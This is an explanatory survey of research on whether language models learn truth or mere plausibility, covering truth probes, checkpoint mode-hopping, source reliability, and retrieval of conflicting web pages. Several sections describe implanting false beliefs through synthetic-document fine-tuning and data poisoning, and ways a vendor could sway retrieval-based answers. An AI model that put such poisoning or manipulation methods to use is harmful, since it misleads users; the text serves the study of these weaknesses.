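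Their datasets included TruthfulQA, whose false answers are popular misconceptions, and the probes did much better than chance on its original text. This may not show that models separate truth from popular error, because a probe trained on TruthfulQA could also rely on the surface features, such as negations, that Namjoo and colleagues found in its true answers.

Likelihood is harder to rule out than style as the property a probe detects, because true statements are usually more likely as text than false ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that many probes miss false statements when a model plays a persona that gets facts wrong. It suggests that this may be because the probes detect likelihood, agreement with the persona, or compliance with instructions instead of truth.

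A small result in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) is more favourable to the optimistic view. The researchers trained one probe to separate true statements from false ones, and another to separate claims that people of an earlier era believed from claims they considered false. The probes' directions were nearly at right angles, so the model seems to represent "people believed this" and "this is true" as different features. However, modern text mostly describes the errors of earlier eras as errors, so a model could learn from frequency alone that humans don't have 48 chromosomes. Compound X is a harder case because most of the corpus still repeats the error.

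### How the signal develops

Ravfogel and colleagues predict that a model first memorises facts and only later learns to separate true text from false. They tested this on copies of Pythia 6.9B saved at different points in its training on web text. They gave each copy of this open model four short factual claims, the first three either all true or all false, and measured how often it completed the fourth correctly. They also measured how much less certain it was after false claims, and how well a probe could tell a true context from a false one.

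| Training step | Correct completions (%) | Extra uncertainty after false statements (entropy) | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2 | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 10,000 | 54.7 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 65.5 | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2 | 0.421 | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5 | 0.479 | 0.818 |
| 130,000 | 85.8 | 0.565 | 0.783 |
| 143,000 | 87.5 | 0.518 | 0.831 |

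Memorisation and the truth signal grew together, without the clear break between stages that the toy model had. Small differences in the last column probably mean little, since the untrained model scored 0.383 where 0.5 would be expected. The overall rise is much too large for noise of that size to explain.

A model that was learning only what people usually write, rather than what is true, would show the same steady rise. The false statements were made by swapping in a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong language for a person, and hardly anyone writes these particular falsehoods. Measuring only a handful of checkpoints can also miss large changes between them. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that the loss on individual texts can suddenly jump or fall while the average over the corpus declines smoothly.

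### Testing truth against plausibility

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which truth and plausibility lead to different answers. The prompt begins with obviously true and obviously false claims, each followed by the correct label. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris, France" is labeled "True", and "The Renaissance began in Japan" is labeled "False". Two rules fit these labels equally well, one based on whether a claim is true and the other on whether it sounds true. The model then has to label a claim for which the rules give different answers.

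One set of test claims has 287 surprising truths, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", each presented after eight labelled examples. The other has 277 common misconceptions, such as "Frogs are reptiles", each presented after 100 examples. The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to "True" and "False", and averaged the results over four random selections of examples.

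Wen and colleagues ran the test on base models from two open families, Olmo 3 (with 7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (with 8 and 70 billion). Olmo 3 has hundreds of public checkpoints and Apertus has a little over 40. They left out the last part of base training, where developers change the mixture of data, so every checkpoint they used came from the same randomly shuffled corpus. The models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as is efficient under a standard rule for allocating computing power, so undertraining can't explain the results.

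In both model families, the models switched back and forth during pretraining between labelling claims by whether they were true and by how they sounded. Wen and colleagues call this mode-hopping. They plot the truth results as curves and give no accuracy figures for them in the text or the appendix.

Their most striking figures come from a different test in the same suite. The prompt gives correctly solved sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. Olmo 3 32B solved 81 per cent of these final sums after training on 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. The swings on the truth test may well be smaller.

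In the truth test, the correct answer is "True" for every surprising truth and "False" for every misconception. A checkpoint that had become more likely to answer "True" would therefore do better on the surprising truths and worse on the misconceptions, even if its handling of truth hadn't changed. A drop on both sets would be better evidence that the checkpoint had switched to judging statements by plausibility.

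The other weakness is that these claims sound wrong to people, but the corpus may still be mostly right about them. The fact about Mercury is common in trivia lists, and most writers who classify frogs call them amphibians. A model could pass by following the majority of its sources, as the frequency calculation predicts. Success on the test therefore wouldn't show that a model can reject a falsehood that dominates the corpus, like the claim about compound X. Failure is more informative, because it suggests the model relied on something even cruder than the majority view. Olmo 3's corpus is public, so researchers could count how often each claim appears there and how often it is corrected.

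### Checks against noise and the effect of size

Wen and colleagues considered several more mundane explanations for the swings. One was that checkpoints simply vary a lot in general. Accuracy on ten common datasets, including word problems and general knowledge, was stable throughout pretraining, and these scores should have swung too if that were the cause.

Accuracy can also exaggerate small changes, since a shift in probability from 51 to 49 per cent turns a right answer into a wrong one. The researchers therefore plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one. The fluctuations remained on all the tests, including the truth test.

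They also checked whether the last few documents before each checkpoint could have caused the swings. One further training step on random documents hardly changed the models' answers, even when the parameter update was unusually large. Averaging the parameters of five successive checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them, although the researchers report this only for the tests with answers in sequence. Together, these checks make it unlikely that mode-hopping is only measurement noise, but they do not rule out a drift towards "True" or "False" on the truth test.

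Larger models generally did better across the suite. On a letter-counting task, Olmo 3 7B stayed near zero throughout pretraining, while the 32B model often succeeded and then suddenly failed. So large models hop too, but on harder tasks. Part of their advantage comes from the extra computation that goes into them, and it disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models at equal computation. They draw these conclusions from the whole suite and do not discuss size separately for the truth test.

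A checkpoint that did well on one dataset often did badly on another. Even between two collections of film reviews, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43. The correlation was usually higher in larger models, but nothing in these results suggests that a single change moves a model from tracking what sounds true to tracking what is true on every subject.

### Selecting data and checkpoints

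Wen and colleagues think the swings come from competition for limited capacity. A model learns shallow patterns early, more general methods have to displace them, and the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevail. In an earlier version, from May 2026, they wrote that the data does determine this.

They tested the idea by further training an intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 32B on three selections from its own corpus. One was random, one came from stretches of the original run that had favoured copying the number pattern, and one came from stretches that had favoured doing the sums. The model kept switching between the two behaviours when trained on the random data, but settled into the intended behaviour with each of the other selections.

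This result is promising for anyone who hopes to influence what a model learns by choosing its documents, but it concerns only the test with sums, and Wen and colleagues call the experiment small and preliminary. They chose the data by its earlier effect on the model, not by genre or reliability, so the experiment does not show whether more trial reports and fewer sales pages would make a model favour truth over plausibility.

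Differences between checkpoints can persist after further training. Wen and colleagues compared two Olmo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well across their suite and one at 4.9 trillion that did badly. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one scored 29.8 per cent. After general post-training, the earlier checkpoint was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer (53 per cent against 21 per cent). Neither test measures truthfulness, but a developer who takes the last checkpoint may not get the one that generalises best.

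### When the truth signal loses

A model that could judge claims only by how they sound should fail the truth test at every checkpoint, except when it drifts towards one answer, but the models sometimes passed. On the sums, Olmo 3 32B went from complete failure back to its old score within 20 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of what it had already processed. It seems unlikely that the model lost and relearned subtraction that quickly, so it probably had the ability all along while a shallower pattern determined its answers. The models may likewise have kept a signal for truth when they wrongly chose what sounded plausible, but Wen and colleagues can't confirm this because they did not train truth probes on these checkpoints.

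Ravfogel and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can contain a signal of truth that doesn't determine its answer. In Llama 3 8B, correct answers become less probable after false sentences, yet a probe on the middle and late layers separated true from false statements with over 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers then took the difference between the model's average activations for true and false statements and added three times that difference at layer 11. The correct answer tended to become more probable again, even after false sentences.

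This worked for a single kind of fact, namely which language someone speaks. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, pushing the activations along directions specific to one subject also made correct answers more likely, but pushing them along the general truth direction made performance slightly worse. So the most general signal probes have found may have little influence on what models output. Later training can also widen the gap between what a model represents and what it answers.

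If an assistant recommends compound X even though its activations mark the claim as false, strengthening that signal could help. But these experiments don't show that the signal tracks truth where most of the corpus is wrong. If the signal matches the vendors' claims instead, strengthening it would only make the assistant more confident that the supplement works.

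## Whether models learn less from documents that look unreliable

A careful reader trusts a claim in an encyclopedia more than the same claim in an anonymous rant. Training a model includes no explicit step for making this distinction. The loss is computed the same way for a token from a sales page as for one from a trial report.

Even if the loss treats all pages equally, a model may still learn less from those that look unreliable, because it can learn to predict a page without using its content to answer questions elsewhere. The relevant test for compound X is how much a sales page changes the model's answers outside that page, and whether the change is smaller when the page looks unreliable.

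### Teaching a model to discount a source

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this with two invented sources. They used the base model Pythia 2.8B and facts about 4,000 famous people, and wrote six questions about each person, such as when the person was born and what they did. They then replaced each name with a meaningless alias, so a training text might pair a question about what "xyz" did with the answer that xyz was a queen.

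Separate training texts, called definitions, linked the aliases to the names. Each consisted of a tag, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The tags were random six-character strings, so they meant nothing to the model beforehand.

In the first stage of fine-tuning, one tag marked definitions that gave the aliases of 1,000 people. These definitions were always correct, so the answers about each alias matched the person named. Another tag marked definitions for 1,000 other people that were always wrong. One might identify "abc" as Socrates, while the answers about abc described somebody who lived in Britain. The definitions and answers were in separate texts, so the model had to connect them across documents to benefit from the reliable tag.

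In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions. The reliable tag marked the definitions for 320 people, the unreliable tag marked those for another 320, and a tag new to the model marked those for a further 320. This stage included no questions or answers, so only the tag indicated whether a definition was reliable. The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

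The model was more accurate about people whose definitions carried the reliable tag than about those whose definitions carried the unreliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues plot the accuracies without listing them and call the differences "small but significant". The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. They ran the experiment with 20 random seeds, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The training loss was essentially the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them equally well, but it made less use of those with the unreliable tag.

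The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains it as an inference about the source's reliability and credits Berglund and colleagues with a similar finding in 2023.

The model only partly discounted wrong definitions. In the first stage, it answered new questions about an alias slightly worse when it had seen a wrong definition than when it had seen none.

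Krasheninnikov and colleagues can't explain why the model, when asked directly for names, did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. When they merged the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag, as expected. The two-stage result suggests that a model may not learn more from a source with a good record than from an unknown one, even when it learns less from a source with a bad record.

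The effect first became noticeable in Pythia models with a billion parameters, and it grew with size. This may be partly because smaller models have learned too little about Socrates to detect a wrong definition. Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models also showed the effect. A much smaller model trained from scratch on a number puzzle showed it weakly, so the effect doesn't require pretraining on ordinary text.

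A source's reputation could also outweigh the evidence. When each tag was right half the time, the tags made no difference, and the model favoured the definitions that fitted the answers. But when the reliable tag was right 95 per cent of the time and the unreliable tag was wrong 95 per cent of the time, the model took up the reliable tag's few wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's few right ones. If pretraining works the same way, a respected journal's rare mistakes would do damage out of proportion to their number.

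### How an update can depend on the source

The researchers' main explanation concerns what a single update does. The gradient of a text, g, is a list of numbers that gives the rate at which the loss on that text changes with each parameter. Training on a definition d moves the parameters a small step, η, against its gradient. To a first approximation, this changes the loss on a question and answer q by:

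ΔL_q ≈ −η · (g_d · g_q)

The product g_d · g_q multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the product is positive, and learning the definition also makes the right answer more likely. If they are at right angles, the model can learn the definition while its answer stays about the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these angles after the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions. The gradients of definitions and their matching questions were better aligned for the reliable tag than for the unreliable one, so an update on a definition tagged as reliable would already improve the model's answers more. The researchers think this alignment is part of the mechanism, but they don't know what produces it. The effect was also weaker with larger batches (more texts per update), though overall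 accuracy fell too. Pretraining uses large batches, so the effect might be weaker there.

The model might instead store both kinds of definition but retrieve only the reliable ones when answering. To test this, the researchers trained probes to predict which tag had introduced an alias, using the model's activations on a question about that alias. The probes failed when the definitions followed the usual order of tag, alias and name. The model therefore probably doesn't retrieve information about the source when it answers, although it might still retrieve facts only from wherever it stores the reliable ones.

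Placing the tag after both the alias and the name eliminated the effect on direct questions about names and weakened it on the other questions. A model processes text from left to right, so it has already predicted the claim by the time it reaches a tag at the end. A disclaimer at the foot of a web page may have little influence for the same reason.

### Formal and casual writing

Web pages don't naturally carry random tags, although developers can add labels during pretraining. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied two features that web pages do have, style and spelling. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting biographies, with different birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects of study and employers. Five texts in one style presented one version, and five in another style presented the other. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all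 the texts, then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability in a short, plain sentence.

The table shows how often the model preferred the version in the style named first. A model with no preference would score 50 per cent. The middle column averages the other four facts.

| Comparison | Birth date (%) | Other four facts (%) | All five facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
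| Newspaper over novel | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.9 |
| Newspaper over social media | 77.6 | 56.5 | 60.7 |
| Scientific report over novel | 75.5 | 58.4 | 61.8 |
| Scientific report over social media | 76.0 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 74.5 | 55.7 | 59.5 |

Models showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports, or between social media and novels. They did prefer formal writing, but unevenly, and birth dates account for much of this preference. It also varied between models. Pythia 6.9B preferred newspapers to social media 77.3 per cent of the time, but good spelling to poor only 53.3 per cent. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers.

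The newspaper versions might have won only because the plain test sentences resembled them, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with sentences in the style of a novel. The newspaper version still won 64.8 per cent of the time.

Researchers have suggested that models learn during pretraining which features of a document go with agreement with the rest of the corpus. To test this, they attributed biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people, they added more neutral texts supporting one group's version than the other's. The model then preferred that group's claims about other people too, which had no extra support. When both groups had equal support, the model had almost no preference. The preference for the better-supported group also appeared when the only clue to the group was whether a volume number was above or below 1,000.

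The preference for newspapers over novels also vanished when both styles had equal support in the fine-tuning data, and it reversed when the novels had nine times as much. This makes it hard to argue that newspaper prose is simply easier to learn.

The experiment partly supports the persona hypothesis, since the model applied a source's record on some people to that source's claims about others. But the record measured agreement with the majority rather than truth, and most pages on food supplements may well be sales copy. Li and colleagues also studied only fine-tuning on invented biographies, and did not test their explanation by changing a pretraining corpus.

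### Removing the marks of credibility

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that models were much less sensitive to a document's source. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains a model on machine-written documents that all support a chosen claim. For each of 24 false claims, they generated about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents, mixed them with as many ordinary web pages, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They count a model as believing a claim, roughly, if it uses the claim in related tasks and maintains it when challenged. For instance, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F might use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven.

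To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers had a language model revise the finished documents in four ways:

- replace invented people and institutions with well-known, credible ones
- replace them with believable fictional ones
- remove all affiliations and other marks of credibility
- replace technical language with lay language

The first three versions were equally effective. The lay version led to lower belief on some measures, most of all on one called Context Comparison. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes this as a test in which the model is given a true and a false account of the subject and has to reason about which is more likely. Those accounts are highly technical, so a model trained on lay documents may have been less prepared for them. The rewriting also tended to make the documents more generic. Because of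 these two problems, the result does not show that the lay documents were less effective because they looked less authoritative.

Other features of the documents mattered much more. Slocum and colleagues began with drafts that contradicted the intended story, mentioned the claim only vaguely, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the drafts consistent with the story and stating the claim directly each raised belief substantially, while making the drafts more realistic did much less.

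The models did resist some claims because of their content. Belief in a claim such as "gravity follows an inverse cube law" was harder to implant and easier to dislodge than belief in a plausible technical falsehood. The probability that the original model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question explained around 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most measures. This resistance is useful against absurd claims, but it offers less protection against plausible ones such as "compound X improves memory".

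Even an explicit warning may not prevent a model from learning a claim. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that fine-tuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues earlier found a milder version of this problem when they used "is" and "is not" as tags. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about attributes such as a person's country.

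Some warnings may work better than others. In an informal follow-up on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan reports that models mostly ignored a plain statement that the document was false, but believed its claim significantly less when the document named a known fiction author or had a credible expert deny the claim. This is one user's early experiment, but it suggests that models may respond to marks of unreliability that resemble those in their pretraining text.

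### Repetition and dose

Slocum and colleagues also varied the number of documents, training on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000. Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Further documents increased belief most for the least plausible claims.

When the researchers kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents, the model's belief in the more plausible claims stayed nearly as high. But its belief in one implausible claim about computer code fell from 80 to 50 per cent when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. Documents from many different prompts had little advantage over paraphrases when the model was asked about the claim directly, but they made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

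Generating the 40,000 documents cost between $16 and $80 per claim, depending on the language model that wrote them, which a vendor could easily afford. However, the documents' 20 million tokens were a large share of the fine-tuning text and would be only about 0.0003 per cent of Olmo 3's final mixture. The experiment doesn't show how much effect they would have at that share.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied the share of falsehoods more directly. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on short texts about 52 well-established facts. Some texts gave the right answer and others a plausible wrong one, such as "ball" for the thing hockey players hit. They varied the share of wrong texts and questioned the models in several formats.

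When 10 per cent of the texts were wrong, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 per cent when half the texts were wrong. When 90 or 100 per cent were wrong, the models gave the false answer more than 55 per cent of the time, and the largest model did so about 64 per cent of the time. The abstract says the rate was already over 55 per cent once half the texts were wrong, but the detailed results don't support that. At every level, about a quarter to a third of the answers didn't clearly match either option. The models' earlier knowledge seems to have protected them somewhat, since they gave the false answer well under half the time when the texts were evenly split.

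The changes tended to be sudden. When all the texts were wrong, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps of four texts each, or fewer than 80 texts per fact. The abstract of an earlier version of *Layer of Truth* concludes that models change their answers after "minimal poisoned exposure". That phrase fairly describes the amount of text, but not the share of it that was false.

These models switched answers after far fewer texts than Slocum and colleagues needed, probably because the models were smaller, the training texts were not diluted with ordinary web pages, and a switch meant only preferring one short answer to another. The training also did some damage beyond the 52 facts. Scores on HellaSwag fell sharply, but results on TruthfulQA and an alignment benchmark stayed largely stable, and the 7-billion-parameter model got better at formal logic. Late in training, the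 models often justified their false answers with repetitive text or fragments, so some of the highest switching rates may come from models that could no longer explain their answers.

The false texts came in five styles, including social media, news and academic writing, but Churina and colleagues' main results combine them. The experiment therefore shows the effect of repetition, but not whether a falsehood does more harm in academic writing than on social media.

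### Weighing the results

A tag's reliability affected how much a model learned from a definition, but an institution's credibility did not affect how much a much larger model learned from a document. Krasheninnikov and colleagues designed their tags to be predictive, with a thousand examples of each and no exceptions in the main experiment. Real marks of credibility are much less dependable. For example, Lasser and colleagues found only a weak relationship between evidential language in politicians' tweets and the reliability of the sites they shared.

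Slocum and colleagues' test could also have missed a small reduction in learning from less credible documents. If they trained on all 40,000 revised documents, they used several times the number usually needed to produce belief, so even a less credible set could have had its full effect. Repeating the comparison with 5,000 documents would be more informative. Their fine-tuning data also contained nothing that contradicted the documents, whereas Li and colleagues' model had to choose between two versions of each fact, which makes a slight preference easier to detect.

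The three versions that performed equally well cited famous institutions, plausible unknown ones or none at all, so none of them looked unreliable either. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, models learned at least as much from text with the new tag as from text with the reliable one, and only the tag with a bad record reduced learning. An unknown institution might well be as effective as a famous one for the same reason. A comparable test by Slocum and colleagues would have attributed the documents to a notorious conspiracy site or a satirical magazine.

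The two findings may both be right. A model can probably learn to discount a source that is clearly and repeatedly wrong, but ordinary differences in prestige seem to have little effect on what it learns. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 models and found that repetition can also override a model's preference between sources when its prompt contains conflicting documents. However, neither of the main experiments involved pretraining on a mixed corpus, which has millions of sources, few of them with a clear track record.

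### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could settle much of this by planting invented facts in a real pretraining corpus. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that a single pretraining run can include many experiments, one of which varies how often particular facts appear. Researchers could write two conflicting versions of each of several hundred facts. For each fact, they would randomly choose one version to put in pages that resemble encyclopedia entries or trial reports, and put the other in pages that resemble sales copy or anonymous rants, so that neither style had the more plausible claims overall.

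They would vary the number of pages for each version and then ask the finished base model about the facts in neutral language. A simple way to analyse its answers would be:

P(A) / P(B) = w · n_A / n_B

Here n_A and n_B are the numbers of pages that support each version, and w is the number of unreliable-looking pages that one reliable-looking page is worth. If w is 1, only the number of pages matters.

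A value of w above 1 could still mean that formal prose is easier to learn from. A second run would therefore make the sales-style pages right and the report-style pages wrong on other planted subjects instead. If w then fell, the model would be tracking reliability, or at least agreement with other pages. The model should have several billion parameters, since Krasheninnikov and colleagues barely detected their effect at one billion.

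For compound X, with 100 trial reports and 900 sales pages, the model would assign the true claim a higher probability than the vendors' claim only if w, the weight of a trial report relative to a sales page, exceeded 9. If w were 3, the sales pages would be substantially discounted, but the model would still assign the vendors' claim a probability of 75 per cent.

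## Whether models weigh evidence above rhetoric in what they read

An assistant with a search tool can use web pages to answer a question about compound X, rather than relying only on what it learned in training. In retrieval-augmented generation, search software copies several pages into the prompt, and the model writes its answer with those pages as context. The model's parameters stay fixed while it processes the pages, so how often the training corpus repeated a claim matters less than how the model uses the text it has just received.

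Suppose the search returns both the vendor's sales page and the trial report. To answer well, the model has to recognise that the sales page is advertising and give it less weight. A model may do the first without doing the second. Researchers test recognition by asking a model whether a text is persuasive, or which of two sources is more reliable. They test weighting by changing a text's wording or source and measuring how much the model's answer changes.

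### Recognising persuasion when asked

Modzelewski and colleagues tested recognition of persuasive text with Persuaficial, a benchmark of about 65,000 machine-written persuasive texts in six languages. They started from human-written texts that annotators had already labelled as persuasive or not. The English texts were news paragraphs, posts on X by diplomats and officials, and comments from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's minds. They took 500 persuasive and 500 non-persuasive texts from each source.

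Besides the subtler rewrites mentioned earlier, four language models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) produced paraphrases, stronger versions, and new persuasive texts based only on a one-sentence factual summary. The same models also served as detectors. They received a list of six strategies, such as attacking someone's reputation or oversimplifying a problem, and were to answer "No" when unsure. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the four detectors.

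| Persuasive texts | News (%) | Diplomats' posts (%) | Reddit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Paraphrased by a model | 73 | 74 | 66 |
| Rewritten to be subtler | 54 | 59 | 58 |
| Rewritten to be stronger | 81 | 78 | 67 |
| Composed freely by a model | 86 | 82 | 69 |

A detector that called every Reddit text persuasive would score 67 per cent, so the results on that data are almost useless. The labels may be part of the problem, because everyone in those conversations is trying to persuade someone, and "non-persuasive" presumably marks the comments that failed to persuade.

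F1 scores don't show whether a detector misses persuasion or raises false alarms, but here it is possible to work that out. All the tests on one source used the same 500 non-persuasive texts, so each detector's number of false alarms, F, stays the same. If it catches T of the 500 persuasive texts, its score is:

F1 = 2T / (T + 500 + F)

On the news paragraphs, GPT-4.1 Mini got the same score, 89.69 per cent, on the freely composed texts of three different models. It would get that score by catching all 500 persuasive texts and raising 115 false alarms. If so, its score on the human-written texts implies that it caught 361 of them, or 72 per cent, while flagging 23 per cent of the non-persuasive paragraphs, which makes it right about three quarters of the time. It caught only about 31 per cent of the subtler rewrites. By the same calculation, Gemini 2.0 Flash caught 71 per cent of those rewrites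 but also flagged 46 per cent of the non-persuasive paragraphs.

The subtler rewrites might be hard to detect because they are no longer persuasive. Two annotators checked 400 of the English machine-written texts and found that almost 98 per cent met the criteria for persuasion. But that figure combines all four kinds of text, so the subtle ones may have met the criteria less often.

Modzelewski and colleagues also compared 196 linguistic features of the human-written and machine-written persuasive texts. The strengthened versions had more comparatives and superlatives, while the subtler ones had more uses of "might" and more plain statements. Because the comparison covered only persuasive texts, it doesn't show which features distinguish persuasive text from neutral text. Still, together with the detection scores, the results suggest that the detectors depend heavily on emphatic wording.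 A sentence like "Compound X might help to maintain a healthy memory" would probably pass as information, though it promotes the supplement just as an emphatic advertisement would.

### When web pages contradict each other

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) was an early study of which page a model's answer agrees with when two pages conflict. The researchers had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on contested subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, then searched Google for pages on each side. From each page they kept the passage most relevant to the question, up to 512 tokens long, without deliberately including the address, date or headings. For Llama 2 Chat, one of five models tested, this gave 2,208 passages on 238 questions.

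The model received one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and had to choose an answer using only those two. Each passage met at least five opponents, in both orders. Its win rate is:

win rate = (comparisons in which the model gave the passage's answer) / (all its comparisons)

Neither readability nor the number of different words was related to the win rate. A positive tone and more predictable wording had small effects that varied between models. Relevance mattered most, and the researchers measured it with a separate program that scores how close a passage is in meaning to the question. In every model except GPT-4, the more relevant passage tended to win.

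Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the "yes" passages. Adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had little effect or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence identifying the question the text was about raised the win rate substantially. For comparison, they also measured the effect of adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end.

"What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?" concludes that models rely too much on relevance and ignore features that people use to judge credibility. The criticism is fair when a model is swayed by an added sentence that repeats the question, since that sentence contains no evidence. A vendor could exploit this by opening a sales page with the customer's question. Ignoring added references is easier to defend, because the model that inserted them had done no research and they added no evidence.

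The test also has no correct answers, and real passages mix evidence with rhetoric. One of the "no" passages on aspartame quotes trade associations attacking a cancer agency's review, but also points out that an observational study could not prove that the sweetener causes cancer. A careful reader would discount the trade associations and keep the point about the study. We can't tell from the passage's win rate which of the two influenced the model.

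Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on current models, but later ones test parts of it. According to *Investigating Context-Faithfulness in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 gave up remembered answers more readily when the prompt stated the contrary evidence in two or three sentences instead of one. In the experiment by Schuster and two co-authors, which found that repetition can override a preference between sources, the models did have such preferences to begin with. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, product or place, identical except for one detail. The researchers compared the model's answer when the tables had no source with its answer when each had one:

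source preference = P(A | sources named) − P(A | no sources named)

All 13 open-weight models favoured a table with a named source over one marked as having none. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. The tables contained no prose, so writing style can't explain these preferences. The models also tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, and a vendor can buy followers.

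Nothing in the prompts showed which version was correct, but most of the models seldom chose the option of saying so. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually preferred the same source as in their answers, but more strongly. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, they named one source as more credible and followed the other in their answers. Fine-tuning reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent, and the models kept at least 72.5 per cent of their original source preferences.

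### Jokes, fan fiction and encyclopedias

Google had this problem in 2024, soon after the full release of AI Overviews, a feature that uses its Gemini model to summarise search results. AI Overviews advised people to add glue to pizza and to eat rocks. Ahdritz and Kleiman write that the advice apparently came from facetious Reddit posts and articles in *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. In July 2025, Google still wasn't showing overviews for the searches that had led to the advice.

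Most people would have recognised the jokes from the site's name. Ahdritz and Kleiman built the Synthetic Media Literacy Test (SMeL Test) to find out whether models use such clues. It has seven types of source: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the *New York Times*, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the story site fanfiction.net, and "Unknown", which consists of rambling conspiratorial documents without an author. GPT-4o wrote documents in each style on 600 invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, so a model can't answer from memory.

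Every document came with a web address, which in many cases gave its source away. The prompt also contained irrelevant web pages and told the model to evaluate the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. The test has three tasks:

- **Ignoring dubious sources.** The model receives one untrustworthy document, from 4chan, fanfiction.net or "Unknown", and a question that the document answers, such as an agency's annual budget. It should reply "I don't know".
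- **Resolving contradictions.** A reliable and an unreliable document give slightly different figures. The model should give the reliable one.
- **Active filtering.** The model writes a factual summary from a reliable and an unreliable document. It should leave out any fact that only the unreliable one contains.

The table shows average error rates for four of the models. The averages in the last two columns cover twelve pairings of a reliable source with an unreliable one.

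| Model | Ignoring dubious sources (%) | Resolving contradictions (%) | Active filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5 | 20.3 | 40.8 |
| o4-mini | 97.4 | 3.5 | 41.7 |
| o3 | 99.7 | 5.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.8 | 9.3 | 23.2 |

On the first task, every model, including several not in the table, repeated the untrustworthy document in more than 35 per cent of cases, and most did so nearly every time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with error rates from 37 per cent for 4chan to 71 per cent for fan fiction. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones from the same family.

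Ahdritz and Kleiman report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, did much better on all three tasks, but the results clearly support this only for contradictions. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, almost never abstained when it should have. On the summaries, it made more errors in eleven of the twelve pairings than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

When a task included a better source, the reasoning models nearly always used it, so they must have detected the difference in quality. But they still used a bad source when a task offered nothing else. An assistant that retrieved both pages about compound X might therefore follow the trial report, yet repeat the sales claim if its search returned only vendors' pages.

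The first task is somewhat unfair, though, because its instructions allowed only an answer or "I don't know". A sensible person who had only a fan-fiction story to go on might instead reply that the story puts the agency's budget at $9.5 billion but is fiction. In the summaries, models could say where a fact came from, and they still included many facts from unreliable sources.

To check that their results didn't depend on machine-written documents, Ahdritz and Kleiman also paired 413 real news articles from Reuters with articles on the same events from unreliable sites. They made each pair contradict each other on a trivial detail, such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Error rates rose to 28.8 per cent for GPT-4o and 24.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the two articles in a pair were closer in style.

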